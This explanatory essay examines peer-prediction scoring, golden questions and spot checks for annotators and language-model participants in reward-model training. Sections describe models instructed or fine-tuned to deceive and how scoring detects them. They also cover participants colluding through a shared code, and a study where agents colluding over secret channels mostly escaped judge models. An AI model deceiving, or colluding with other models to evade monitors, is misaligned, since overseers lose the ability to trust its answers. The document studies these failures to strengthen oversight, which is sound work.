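The method uses two sets of models. *Participants* answer questions, such as which of two responses is better. *Experts* only predict what participants will say, and they can be much weaker models. In each round, one participant is the *source*, whose answer the designer is scoring, and another is the *target*. An expert gives the probability of the target's answer twice, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source scores

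log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The roles rotate among the participants and experts, and the total scores determine the ranking of the answers. Each expert receives the sum of its two log-probabilities as its score, so it does best by predicting honestly.

In the paper's illustration, three participants answer a question about the law of evidence, and one of them, Eve, invents a "mind-reading specialist". The expert assigns another participant's answer a log-probability of −309.0 on its own and −325.4 given Eve's answer, so Eve loses 16.4. Her total is −16.7, while the other two score 34.9 and 33.8. The numbers are large because the expert predicts every word of a long answer.

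A simpler example uses the 0.9 pool and a choice between two responses, A and B. Ana is the source, Ben is the target, and the expert shares their prior. The expert initially gives Ben a 74% chance of saying A, which rises to 78.4% if Ana says A and falls to 61.5% if she says B.

| Ana's report | Her score if Ben says A | Her score if Ben says B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| B | −0.18 | +0.39 |

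If Ana finds B better, she expects +0.037 for saying B and −0.036 for saying A. If she finds A better, she expects +0.005 for saying A and −0.060 for saying B.

This is the logarithmic payment of Miller and colleagues, minus a baseline that Ana can't affect. But here the expert supplies the probabilities of Ben's answers, so the designer doesn't need to know them as long as the expert does.

The baseline also makes unanimous answers less attractive. If everyone always says A, an expert who has learned this gives A a probability of 1 both times. Everyone then scores zero, compared with an average of 0.013 for honest participants.

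The main algorithm, as printed, also lets each participant serve as its own target. An expert who has just read an answer can predict it perfectly, so this round gives higher rewards for rarer answers. With four participants in the 0.9 pool, Ana would then expect 0.32 for honestly saying A and 1.17 for falsely saying B. Anyone implementing the method should leave this round out, as the proofs do.

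### What a shared prior guarantees

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, which the designer doesn't have to know. Honesty is then a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff.

The proof has two parts. First, if the expert is honest, Ana's honest report leads it to her own forecast, which a proper scoring rule rewards most. Second, when everyone is honest, her average score is the *mutual information* between her answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and participants can't increase it by each distorting their own answers.

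A full label swap still yields the same payoff as honesty once the expert has adjusted. According to the theorem, honesty also gives *every* agent its highest payoff, but the proof covers only participants, and the claim fails for experts. In the 0.9 pool, an expert's average payoff is −1.13 per pair of participants when they are honest and zero when everyone always says A. Training the experts too would therefore give them a reason to prefer predictable answers.

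### When the priors differ

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. Witkowski and Parkes avoided this assumption by asking people for forecasts before and after reading. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem instead relies on having many participants and experts. It assumes that all their priors are drawn independently from one population, and it averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

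Two quantities describe the population. I₀ is the largest change, on a logarithmic scale, that one participant's answer can make to the probability of another's. L₀ is the largest difference, on the same scale, between the probabilities that two priors give the same answer. With probability 1 − δ, a participant can gain at most ε by lying if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

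(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both 1, so that each kind of change is at most a factor of 2.7. With two possible answers, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives 320 × log 60, or about 1,310 participants and as many experts.

An ε of 0.1 is also a weak guarantee. In the 0.9 pool, a participant who always says A without reading scores only 0.019 less than an honest one, so a rule that allows a gain of up to 0.1 from dishonesty may not keep anyone honest. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 17,500 participants. Even this may be too few, because the derivation in the appendix has ε² where the theorem has ε, and Hoeffding's inequality, the proof's main tool, normally produces the square. With ε² in the formula, the requirement is about 17,500 participants for an ε of 0.1 and over three million for 0.01.

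Free-form answers raise the number of participants needed again, because there are so many possible answers. For the paper's example of all texts of up to 1,024 characters, the designer would need about 1.6 million participants, even with the theorem's own formula and an ε of 0.1.

Differences between priors can also reward dishonesty, and adding participants doesn't fix this. Suppose half the population shares Ana's prior and the other half has its mirror image, with B as the favourite. Averaged over many experts, the chance that a target says A is 50% at first, 58.4% after a report of A and 41.6% after a report of B. If Ana finds B better, she still expects 61.5% of targets to say A, so she expects −0.054 for honestly saying B and +0.025 for saying A. These figures stay the same however large the pool is. If she always says A, she gains 0.020 on average over honesty, although according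 to the formula, about 12,000 participants and experts would limit the gain to 0.01.

The gap seems to come from a step in the proof that replaces each participant's own prior with the population's average. The result may hold for a participant who doesn't yet know which prior it will have, but a trained model already has one and answers from it. Qiu and colleagues say the theorem shows that lies tailored to particular individuals no longer benefit the liar in a large, varied pool. That is plausible, but it is weaker than showing that a participant who knows its own beliefs are unusual has an incentive to be honest.

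### Recovering a model trained to deceive

The participants in the training experiment were four copies of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers told one copy to deceive. The one expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. Neither theorem covers this arrangement, because such a small model can't be expected to share Llama's prior and the pool is hundreds of times smaller than the second theorem requires.

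The researchers combined seven existing datasets into 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs, each made of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question.

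The original model was right 50.80% of the time. The repair had these results:

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The paper says that training recovers "most" of the drop, but it recovers only slightly more than half. The recovery had also stalled, with accuracy changing by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the last 3,200 steps in any of the three cases.

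The comparison with a judge is more impressive. The researchers asked a model to grade each answer from 1 to 10 and built training pairs from its grades. Repair worked less well with these pairs, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or a Mistral model about 50 times as large. Very small models make poor judges. In a related test, one with 360 million parameters gave average grades above 9 in every domain. But a model that can't grade an answer may still detect that one text makes another more likely.

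Because the judges graded the same kind of answers, the difference comes from the ranking. The size of the recovery is harder to interpret because three of the four participants were undamaged and answering honestly. The pairs therefore let the damaged model learn from copies of itself from before the damage, which a developer would not have if all its models had learned to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method withstands optimization pressure, in line with their second theorem. But they fixed the training pairs in advance, so the model couldn't try new answers, see how they scored and look for ones that fooled the expert. The experiment shows that the score can pick out useful training data, but it doesn't test whether models stay honest when they adapt to the score and to one another.

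### Why a weaker expert did better

In another set of experiments, the researchers measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. In each test, all the participants were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the researchers told some of them to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

The scores separated the two groups better when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Judges became less accurate as the size gap grew, and were worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, although only one combination had a gap that large, the 27-billion-parameter participants with the smallest expert.

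The researchers explain the pattern by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict what a defendant will say after hearing an informant. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on the informant's testimony, so a lie does more damage to the prediction and brings the liar a larger penalty.

This effect can be strong. Suppose A is better, the source has found this out, and the target is right 80% of the time. If the expert starts at 50/50, an honest source scores 0.45 more on average than one that lies. If the expert is already 95% sure that A is better, the advantage is only 0.03. The explanation assumes that a weak expert can still understand testimony about a problem it can't solve, but some experts must be too weak to do so.

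Style may also have affected the results. The expert predicts the whole written answer, including its reasoning, and sees three earlier answers by the same participants. Honest copies of one model write alike, so an expert might penalize a deceptive copy partly for sounding different. Two further tests used participants from different model families, and one of these tests included a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. The researchers saw the same trend with that model, so style is less likely to be the whole explanation.

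The scores also separated the groups better with more participants, in tests of up to 16. Using several experts together tended to work better than using the best single expert, provided that smaller experts got more weight. The researchers take this as support for the second theorem, but averaging over more rounds would reduce noise even if the theorem were false.

The method's usefulness depends heavily on the subject. Across models and domains, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Reward-model comparisons often concern tone or judgement, which are closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

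The researchers recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the designer still needs some of these golden questions. Scoring all 37,079 questions with two participants and one 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge.

### When most participants lie

Both theorems cover only the case where one participant lies while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report first tests with one, two or three deceptive participants out of four. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant lied, but higher when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two lied, and the results were mixed when three did.

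The researchers also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall even when three of the four participants lied. They also note that peer prediction can often distinguish one honest participant from one deceptive one, which majority voting can't do.

Each of these liars was instructed to deceive separately, and they had not agreed on what to say. Suppose instead that participants share a code that turns each question into an arbitrary-looking A or B. Each answer then reveals the others completely, and everyone scores 0.69 on average, about 50 times what honest participants score in the 0.9 pool. The first theorem rules this out by assuming that each participant's report depends only on its own answer. The gain would disappear if the expert knew the code,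 because it could then predict the answers. A weak expert helps against a lone liar, but it is a liability against a group because it is the least likely to work out the code.

Models sometimes collude when they can communicate privately. *Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents with ordinary instructions a secret channel during cooperative tasks. In 58% of the models tested, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the group, but judge models noticed a clear increase in collusion in only 11%. When the researchers told agents to collude, both figures were 79%. A designer can deny annotators a private channel, but copies of one model may settle on the same shortcut without one.

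Training might also end somewhere other than the honest equilibrium. If all participants already give the same answer every time, one model can't raise its score by changing its answers, so training doesn't push it to change. If most participants deceive and the expert resembles the Mistral model, deceptive answers score higher, and training on the score would make deception more common. Some learners converge to honesty under Correlated Agreement, but Qiu and colleagues don't prove that models trained on their score do. They list training all three roles together as future work.

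Others have started to use similar rewards. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies peer prediction to models that train themselves, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to discourage models from flattering their users. No independent replication of Qiu and colleagues' experiments seems to be public.

### Honest models that make the same mistake

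Even if every annotator is honest, their feedback can train a model to be wrong. In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but most people say three. The setters of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, also got it wrong when they used the puzzle in 1982.

Suppose most participants honestly answer three, and Ana answers four, which is correct. An ideal expert would recognize the puzzle from her reasoning and predict that the others will answer three, so Ana's score would not suffer. A weak expert may instead become more confident that the others will answer four, and Ana would then score badly. Training on these scores would teach the model to answer three.

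Language models often make the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models from different developers. Each model was right about 82% of the time. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by one percentage point, compared with the roughly nine points expected if their errors had been independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models have more closely correlated errors.

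Adding more models helps very little. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance that remains in an average over models when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging 1,310 models is only about as reliable as averaging 1.7 independent ones. The second theorem requires independent priors rather than independent errors, but models trained on much the same text are unlikely to have either.

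Using different models removes only part of the overlap in their failures. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models understood their teammates in tasks that included the card game Hanabi, and found that copies of one model failed together far more often than chance would predict. Most of the excess came from cases that are hard for every model, and mixing models doesn't make those cases easier.

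Knowledge that only one model has creates a different problem. If Ana knows something that no other participant knows, that knowledge won't help an expert predict the others' answers, so the score gives her no reason to mention it. This matters most for the use Qiu and colleagues have in mind, where one model may be more capable than all its peers. In their slides, they propose a large and varied pool, so that no model can be sure it alone knows something, and they suggest the same remedy for collusion. They add that they are not satisfied with it for either problem and regard it as a heuristic.

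They also suggest adding people to the pool, both to represent human preferences and to make the participants more varied. People probably make different mistakes from language models, as long as they don't paste in a model's answers. But people's priors probably differ more from the models' priors than the models' priors differ from one another. That raises L₀ and means more participants know, as Ana does, that their beliefs are far from the average.

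## How do real annotators respond to checks and payments?

Under peer prediction, annotators have to reason about other annotators they don't know. With a golden question, they only have to believe that the designer knows the answer and will pay them for giving it, so their beliefs about one another don't matter. But an annotator who knows how the check works can still do just enough to pass it.

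### Aiming for the pass mark

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a common arrangement in which a company pays a base wage, mixes n golden questions into the work, and adds a bonus if the annotator does well enough on them. In the model, the annotator dislikes risk and chooses how careful to be, and each increase in care is more tiring than the last.

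Undeserved failures don't disappear quickly as golden questions are added, even though more questions make the test more accurate. To see why, suppose Ana has 1,000 comparisons to judge. Reading one takes effort worth three cents, and she guesses whenever she doesn't read. The golden questions are easy enough that she always gets them right if she reads them. She earns a $30 bonus for getting at least 80 of the 100 golden questions right. The designer would like her to read 80% of the comparisons, which would give her an average of 90% on the golden questions. She would then fail less than once in a thousand times.

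But Ana can work this out too. If she reads only 73%, she saves about $2 of effort, and her chance of failing rises to about 3%, which costs her 80 cents on average. To keep her reading 80%, the designer has to raise the pass mark to 84 or 85. An annotator who does exactly what the designer wants will then fail between 2% and 4% of the time. Adding golden questions would let Ana reduce her effort to a level closer to the pass mark, so the designer would have to raise the mark closer to 90.

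Liu and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the annotator's care were fixed and well above the pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as n grew. When the company wants to hold a strategic annotator to a given level of care, the best variance it can guarantee is of order 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 golden questions to 400 then cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.3. The company also pays more, because an annotator who dislikes risk wants compensation for undeserved failures. Its loss, compared with being able to see the annotator's care directly, is at most of the same order as the variance.

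The company can instead pay for each golden question answered correctly. Its loss then falls in proportion to 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove in a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, that no contract can achieve a faster rate. Unlike a pass mark, however, payment per question doesn't assure the company that annotators' care will stay close to a chosen level.

### Choosing the questions and testing them on people

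Liu and colleagues conclude from the model that a golden question should have an answer that nearly everybody accepts, since otherwise a wrong answer may only reflect unusual taste. The question should also look like the others, or annotators will be careful only on the golden ones.

To find such questions cheaply, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keep those where its predictions are most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the most confident 10% of comparisons. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions and having experts screen the final set.

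The two criteria conflict. The clearest comparisons are also the easiest, so an annotator who skims may get them right and still misjudge the close comparisons. A reward model that favours long responses may also select golden questions in which the longer response is preferred.

The researchers tested their selection method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant saw nine pairs of responses from a safety dataset and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine were golden questions. For 45 people, these looked like all the others. For the other 45, an added line said that the two questions were attention checks and which response to select. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both golden questions right.

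| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if both right | Accuracy on the other seven, if at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled as attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions therefore separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. But the two gaps differ by only four points, less than the 14 points that one question out of seven is worth, and the researchers report no significance test. The instructions also complicate the comparison. In one labelled check, participants had to select a response explaining how to hurt a former partner, so anyone who missed the instruction and correctly chose the safer response failed.

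Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment shows how well the questions sort people, not whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It is still more relevant than most research on truth-telling payments, because its participants were paid to make the kind of comparisons used to train reward models.

### When there is no known answer

Golden questions work well for safety because most people agree about clear cases. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues examine what happens when a company instead has an expert recheck a sample of ordinary comparisons.

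Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, and Ana and the expert each choose as a randomly selected person would. If Ana reads carefully, they agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If she clicks at random, they agree 50% of the time. It takes about 2,500 checks for this two-point gap to exceed two standard deviations of chance variation. If 90% of people prefer A, careful reading raises agreement to 82%, and ten checks are enough.

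Using four real datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks it takes to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one. For three of the datasets, in which most comparisons are close calls, it took between 100 and 500 checks to bring the error rate down to a reasonable level. These figures are optimistic because they assume the checker knows exactly what share of the public prefers each response. An annotator might judge 1,000 comparisons a week, and a company that could afford to have experts recheck several hundred of them could hire the experts as annotators instead, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

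Their alternative is to show an annotator some comparisons twice. If Ana reads carefully both times, she will usually give the same answer, whatever her taste. If she changes her mind 5% of the time when reading carefully, her two answers will match 95% of the time, compared with 50% if she clicks at random. This holds even when the public is evenly split. In the researchers' calculations, this test often needed far fewer samples than expert checks.

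But a consistent annotator isn't necessarily careful. Someone who always chooses the longer response will pass the test every time, and so will someone who slants every answer the same way. The test also works only if careful annotators have stable preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt.

Neither method suits people who compare responses to their own prompts in a chat product. *Users as Annotators* points out that the company can't choose these users' questions or make them answer twice. The paper instead uses how often each user prefers a stronger model's response to a weaker model's. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time, a user who pays attention to half the comparisons will choose it 62% of the time, and one who always clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time. The company can estimate each user's attention from this rate, but only if it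 knows the rate for careful users. Otherwise, it can't tell a careful user comparing two similar models from a careless user comparing two very different ones. The paper suggests having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate the careful users' rate.

In the main tests, 400 simulated users each judged 50 comparisons, with a reward model standing in for an attentive user's judgement. The researchers kept the labels of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on them. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. Filtering had no effect when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then choose that model's responses equally often.

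These users were built to follow the researchers' model of attention, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave. Over 50 comparisons, a real user's share would also vary by six or seven percentage points by chance alone. The paper suggests rewarding attentive users with credits or badges, but users who understood the reward could earn it by learning to recognize the stronger model's style.

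### Paying people to match one another

Peer prediction has several equilibria, and Miller and colleagues thought people would naturally choose the honest one. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

Players imagined themselves as children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be of type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest gummy bears, or type B, where 70% were M&M's. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, and paid each player based on their own report and the other players' reports. Players were in small groups for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see a summary of past reports but could not talk. Each player received a dollar for taking part, plus their average payment per round.

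The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% all M&M's, about 5% honest |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all gummy bears, under 4% honest |
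| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None honest |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% all M&M's, none honest |

Under the first rule, players found the most profitable uninformative equilibrium without communicating. Under the second, many settled on gummy bears, which paid no more than M&M's but were the more common sweet, at 55%. Several said afterwards that this was why they chose them. The last two rules discouraged unanimous answers but didn't produce honest groups. More than half the players under the third rule used a strategy close to random, possibly because they found the payments confusing.

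In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with only 15% to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

That condition matters for annotation because an annotator must read two responses, whereas a player only had to look at a sweet to know what it was, and a flat fee gives annotators no reason to do the reading. The experiment also made collusion easier than it usually is in annotation, since the same few players stayed together and saw one another's past reports. The flat-fee players saw no one else's reports, so the payment may not explain the whole difference in honesty. None of the rules compared reports across tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does, so it would have paid nothing to a group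 that always said "M&M's".

The Bayesian Truth Serum has produced a more encouraging result. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 study by John and colleagues that asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Those under the serum admitted to more of them than a control group did. The researchers couldn't check the answers, but people have little reason to confess to things they haven't done. The survey asked about past conduct, so it doesn't show whether the payment would make anyone read more carefully.

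### Explaining the payment can make reports worse

Several mechanisms that don't need a known prior ask annotators for forecasts and pay for them with a proper scoring rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to such a rule as the theory predicts. They used the *binarized* scoring rule, in which a quadratic score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. Miller and colleagues suggested this remedy for risk aversion.

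Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, and then had to report it. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true probability was 80%, an honest report won 84% of the time overall. A report of 70% won 83% of the time, so understating the probability by ten percentage points lowered the overall chance of winning by only one point. It also raised the chance of winning if the urn was blue from 36% to 51%.

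About 60 students took part in each version. All of them were told that an honest answer gave the best chance of winning, but they received different amounts of detail:

| What participants knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
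| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

When participants had full details, their false reports tended to fall between the truth and 50%. Some students wrote that they stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. In another version, participants began without the details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

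This bias in one annotator's forecasts could change what another annotator reports. In Witkowski and Parkes's robust mechanism, the designer adjusts Ben's forecast to score Ana's signal. If Ana finds B better in the 0.9 pool and Ben forecasts honestly, she gains 0.14 by reporting B. If he shades his forecasts of 78.4% and 61.5% down to 70% and 55%, her gain falls to 0.06. If he always forecasts 50%, she loses 0.23 by reporting B and does better to report A.

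The findings suggest telling annotators that honesty pays best and giving the formula only to those who ask. One of the 60 students who didn't see the details asked for them afterwards. But annotators who do the same work for months will see what they earn, much like the students who received feedback. The experiment also used probabilities that participants already knew. Forecasting a colleague's preference is harder, and neither this study nor *Trick or Treat* involved comparing responses.

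### Asking the same chatbot

The players in *Trick or Treat* had to settle on one answer for every round. Annotators can coordinate more easily with a *cheap signal*, something they can observe without doing the work, such as which response is longer. A chatbot's opinion is also a cheap signal, and annotators can use it without agreeing among themselves. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarization task.

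In the 50/50 pool, where annotators are right 80% of the time, honest ones earn an average of 18 cents per comparison under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule when a match is worth a dollar. If Ana copies a chatbot that is right 85% of the time and makes different mistakes from people, she matches an honest colleague 71% of the time and earns 21 cents. She therefore earns more by copying even if everyone else is honest, and she saves the effort of reading. If all annotators copy the same answers, each earns 50 cents.

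Real labels show a similar pattern. In a dataset of comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human's than two experts' labels were to each other. Chatbot labels may be accurate, but a designer who pays people for them could get them more cheaply from the chatbot, and learns nothing about where people disagree with it.

### Why peer payments can weaken spot checks

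A designer could break such a pattern by having a trusted evaluator judge some of the comparisons and paying annotators to match those judgments. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a designer who can do this may be better off without peer prediction.

For example, suppose the longer response is better 60% of the time, careful readers are right 80% of the time, and reading takes effort worth three cents. The designer pays a flat fee, plus a dollar for each correct answer on a checked comparison. On those comparisons, reading earns an average of 20 cents more than choosing the longer response. If annotators can't tell which comparisons the designer will check, the designer needs to check 15% of them to cover the three cents.

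Suppose the designer also uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at a dollar a match, on the unchecked comparisons, and everyone else is choosing the longer response. Ana earns 50 cents on each of these comparisons if she does the same. If she reads, she matches the others 56% of the time and earns six cents. The checks now have to make up for the 44 cents she gives up by reading as well as her effort, so the designer has to check about 73% of the comparisons to make reading worthwhile. Halving the peer payment lowers this to 60%, and removing the payment lowers it to 15% again.

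The result reverses if the other annotators already read carefully. Ana then earns 18 cents from the peer payment by reading and six cents by choosing the longer response, so she has a reason to read even if the designer checks nothing. Peer payments can help keep a group reading carefully, but they make it harder to change the behavior of a group that has found a shortcut. Spot checks are less risky for a designer who doesn't know which kind of group they have.

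Spot checks still need a trusted evaluator who can answer the questions. On questions of taste, paying annotators to match that evaluator brings back the problem that experts can disagree with careful annotators. Peer prediction is most attractive for those questions, but they are also where the designer is least likely to notice that annotators share a shortcut.

### Discounting what a chatbot would have said

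If the designer knows what the shortcut is, they can remove the reward for using it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the designer also has a chatbot label the comparisons. The designer then applies Correlated Agreement, but takes the baseline only from comparisons where the chatbot gave the same answer.

In the example with the 85% accurate chatbot, annotators who copy it say A on every comparison where it chose A. Among these comparisons, they match as often across different ones as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Honest readers still match 68% of the time on the same comparison but only 59% across different ones, so they earn about nine cents. That is half what they earned before, because the designer no longer pays for agreement that the chatbot could have predicted.

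The method depends on the designer's chatbot resembling the one annotators use. If they all copy a different chatbot that disagrees with the designer's on 20% of comparisons, their answers match every time on the same comparison and 68% of the time across different ones. They earn 32 cents, more than three times what honest readers earn.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no strategy earns noticeably more than honesty if the designer's labels account for nearly all the agreement that chatbots produce. If annotators cheat only in simple ways, such as reading some comparisons and copying or guessing the rest, a weaker condition is enough: after the adjustment, people must still agree with one another more closely than chatbots agree with people or with other chatbots.

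They tested both conditions on labels of offensive social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons between language model responses, using five language models. The weaker condition generally held when the designer and the cheaters used the same model, but the stronger one generally failed even then. An annotator who reads the responses and then blends their own view with a chatbot's could therefore still benefit.

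The researchers then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen real annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scoring method | Average on the comparisons | Level exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
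| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Correlated Agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Adjusted for the chatbot's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The adjusted method beat Correlated Agreement by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the social media comments, so most of the benefit came on the kind of data that reward models use. In nearly all the cases tested, chatbot labels for half of the comparisons were enough for the adjusted method to do better than Correlated Agreement.

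Some real annotators scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder comparisons or were also cheating. A designer could use the scores to choose whose work to inspect, but basing wages on them would underpay some honest people. Nobody in the study knew about the scoring or earned money from it, so the study tests detection but doesn't show how annotators would adapt. They might switch to a chatbot the designer hasn't tried. The five models are also much weaker than those available in 2026. The method would stop working if, even after the adjustment, a newer model's answers were closer to people's answers than people's answers are to each other.

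## Do honest answers give a sound reward model when the annotators change?

Suppose a payment rule works perfectly, so every annotator reads both responses and reports honestly. What the reward model learns still depends on who the annotators are. In a made-up example, some annotators prefer concise responses to detailed ones by a score difference of +1, so they choose the concise response 73% of the time. The others have a difference of −2 and choose it 12% of the time. The designer pools all the labels and fits a single Bradley-Terry difference. The arithmetic gives:

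| Share of annotators who prefer concise | Labels for concise | Fitted difference | Average of the annotators' own differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54.8% | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 65% | 51.7% | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 48.6% | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | −0.50 |

If a new contractor takes over and the annotator pool goes from 70/30 to 50/50, the reward model switches from favouring concise responses to favouring detailed ones. No annotator lied or changed their mind, so a payment rule has no dishonesty to correct. If the designer keeps the old labels and adds an equal number of new ones, the mix is 60/40 and the fitted difference is −0.05, which describes neither pool.

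The 65% row shows a separate problem: the fit ranks concise responses above detailed ones, although detailed ones would benefit annotators more on average. This happens because the fit averages how often people choose each response, and a preference twice as strong moves that frequency only about 1.65 times as far from 50%.

### A pooled fit counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating each of the others. The result applies when labels depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a model that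 can give each response any score. The ranking follows because the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, apart from a small adjustment that keeps scores finite, and a response needs a higher score to have more predicted wins.

A response can win the most comparisons without being the one most people prefer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of the 15 comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's and predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

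Without green, blue would have won by three to two, so the result depends on which other responses are in the dataset as well as on who judges them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near copies of a response can also change the winner. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), RLHF can fall arbitrarily far short of the best average benefit if the comparison pairs aren't independent draws from one distribution.

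The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If one of the three people who like blue falsely ranks green above red, red loses a win and ties with blue. If two of them do, blue comes first. The lie doesn't hurt them, because green is still far behind. Annotators who choose with some noise can also exaggerate, as in the warnings example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a minority has much more at stake. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on pooled feedback learns to favor answers that omit the grant, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money. If annotators gave honest numerical ratings on a common scale, ordinary regression would recover the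 average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of the average benefits from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

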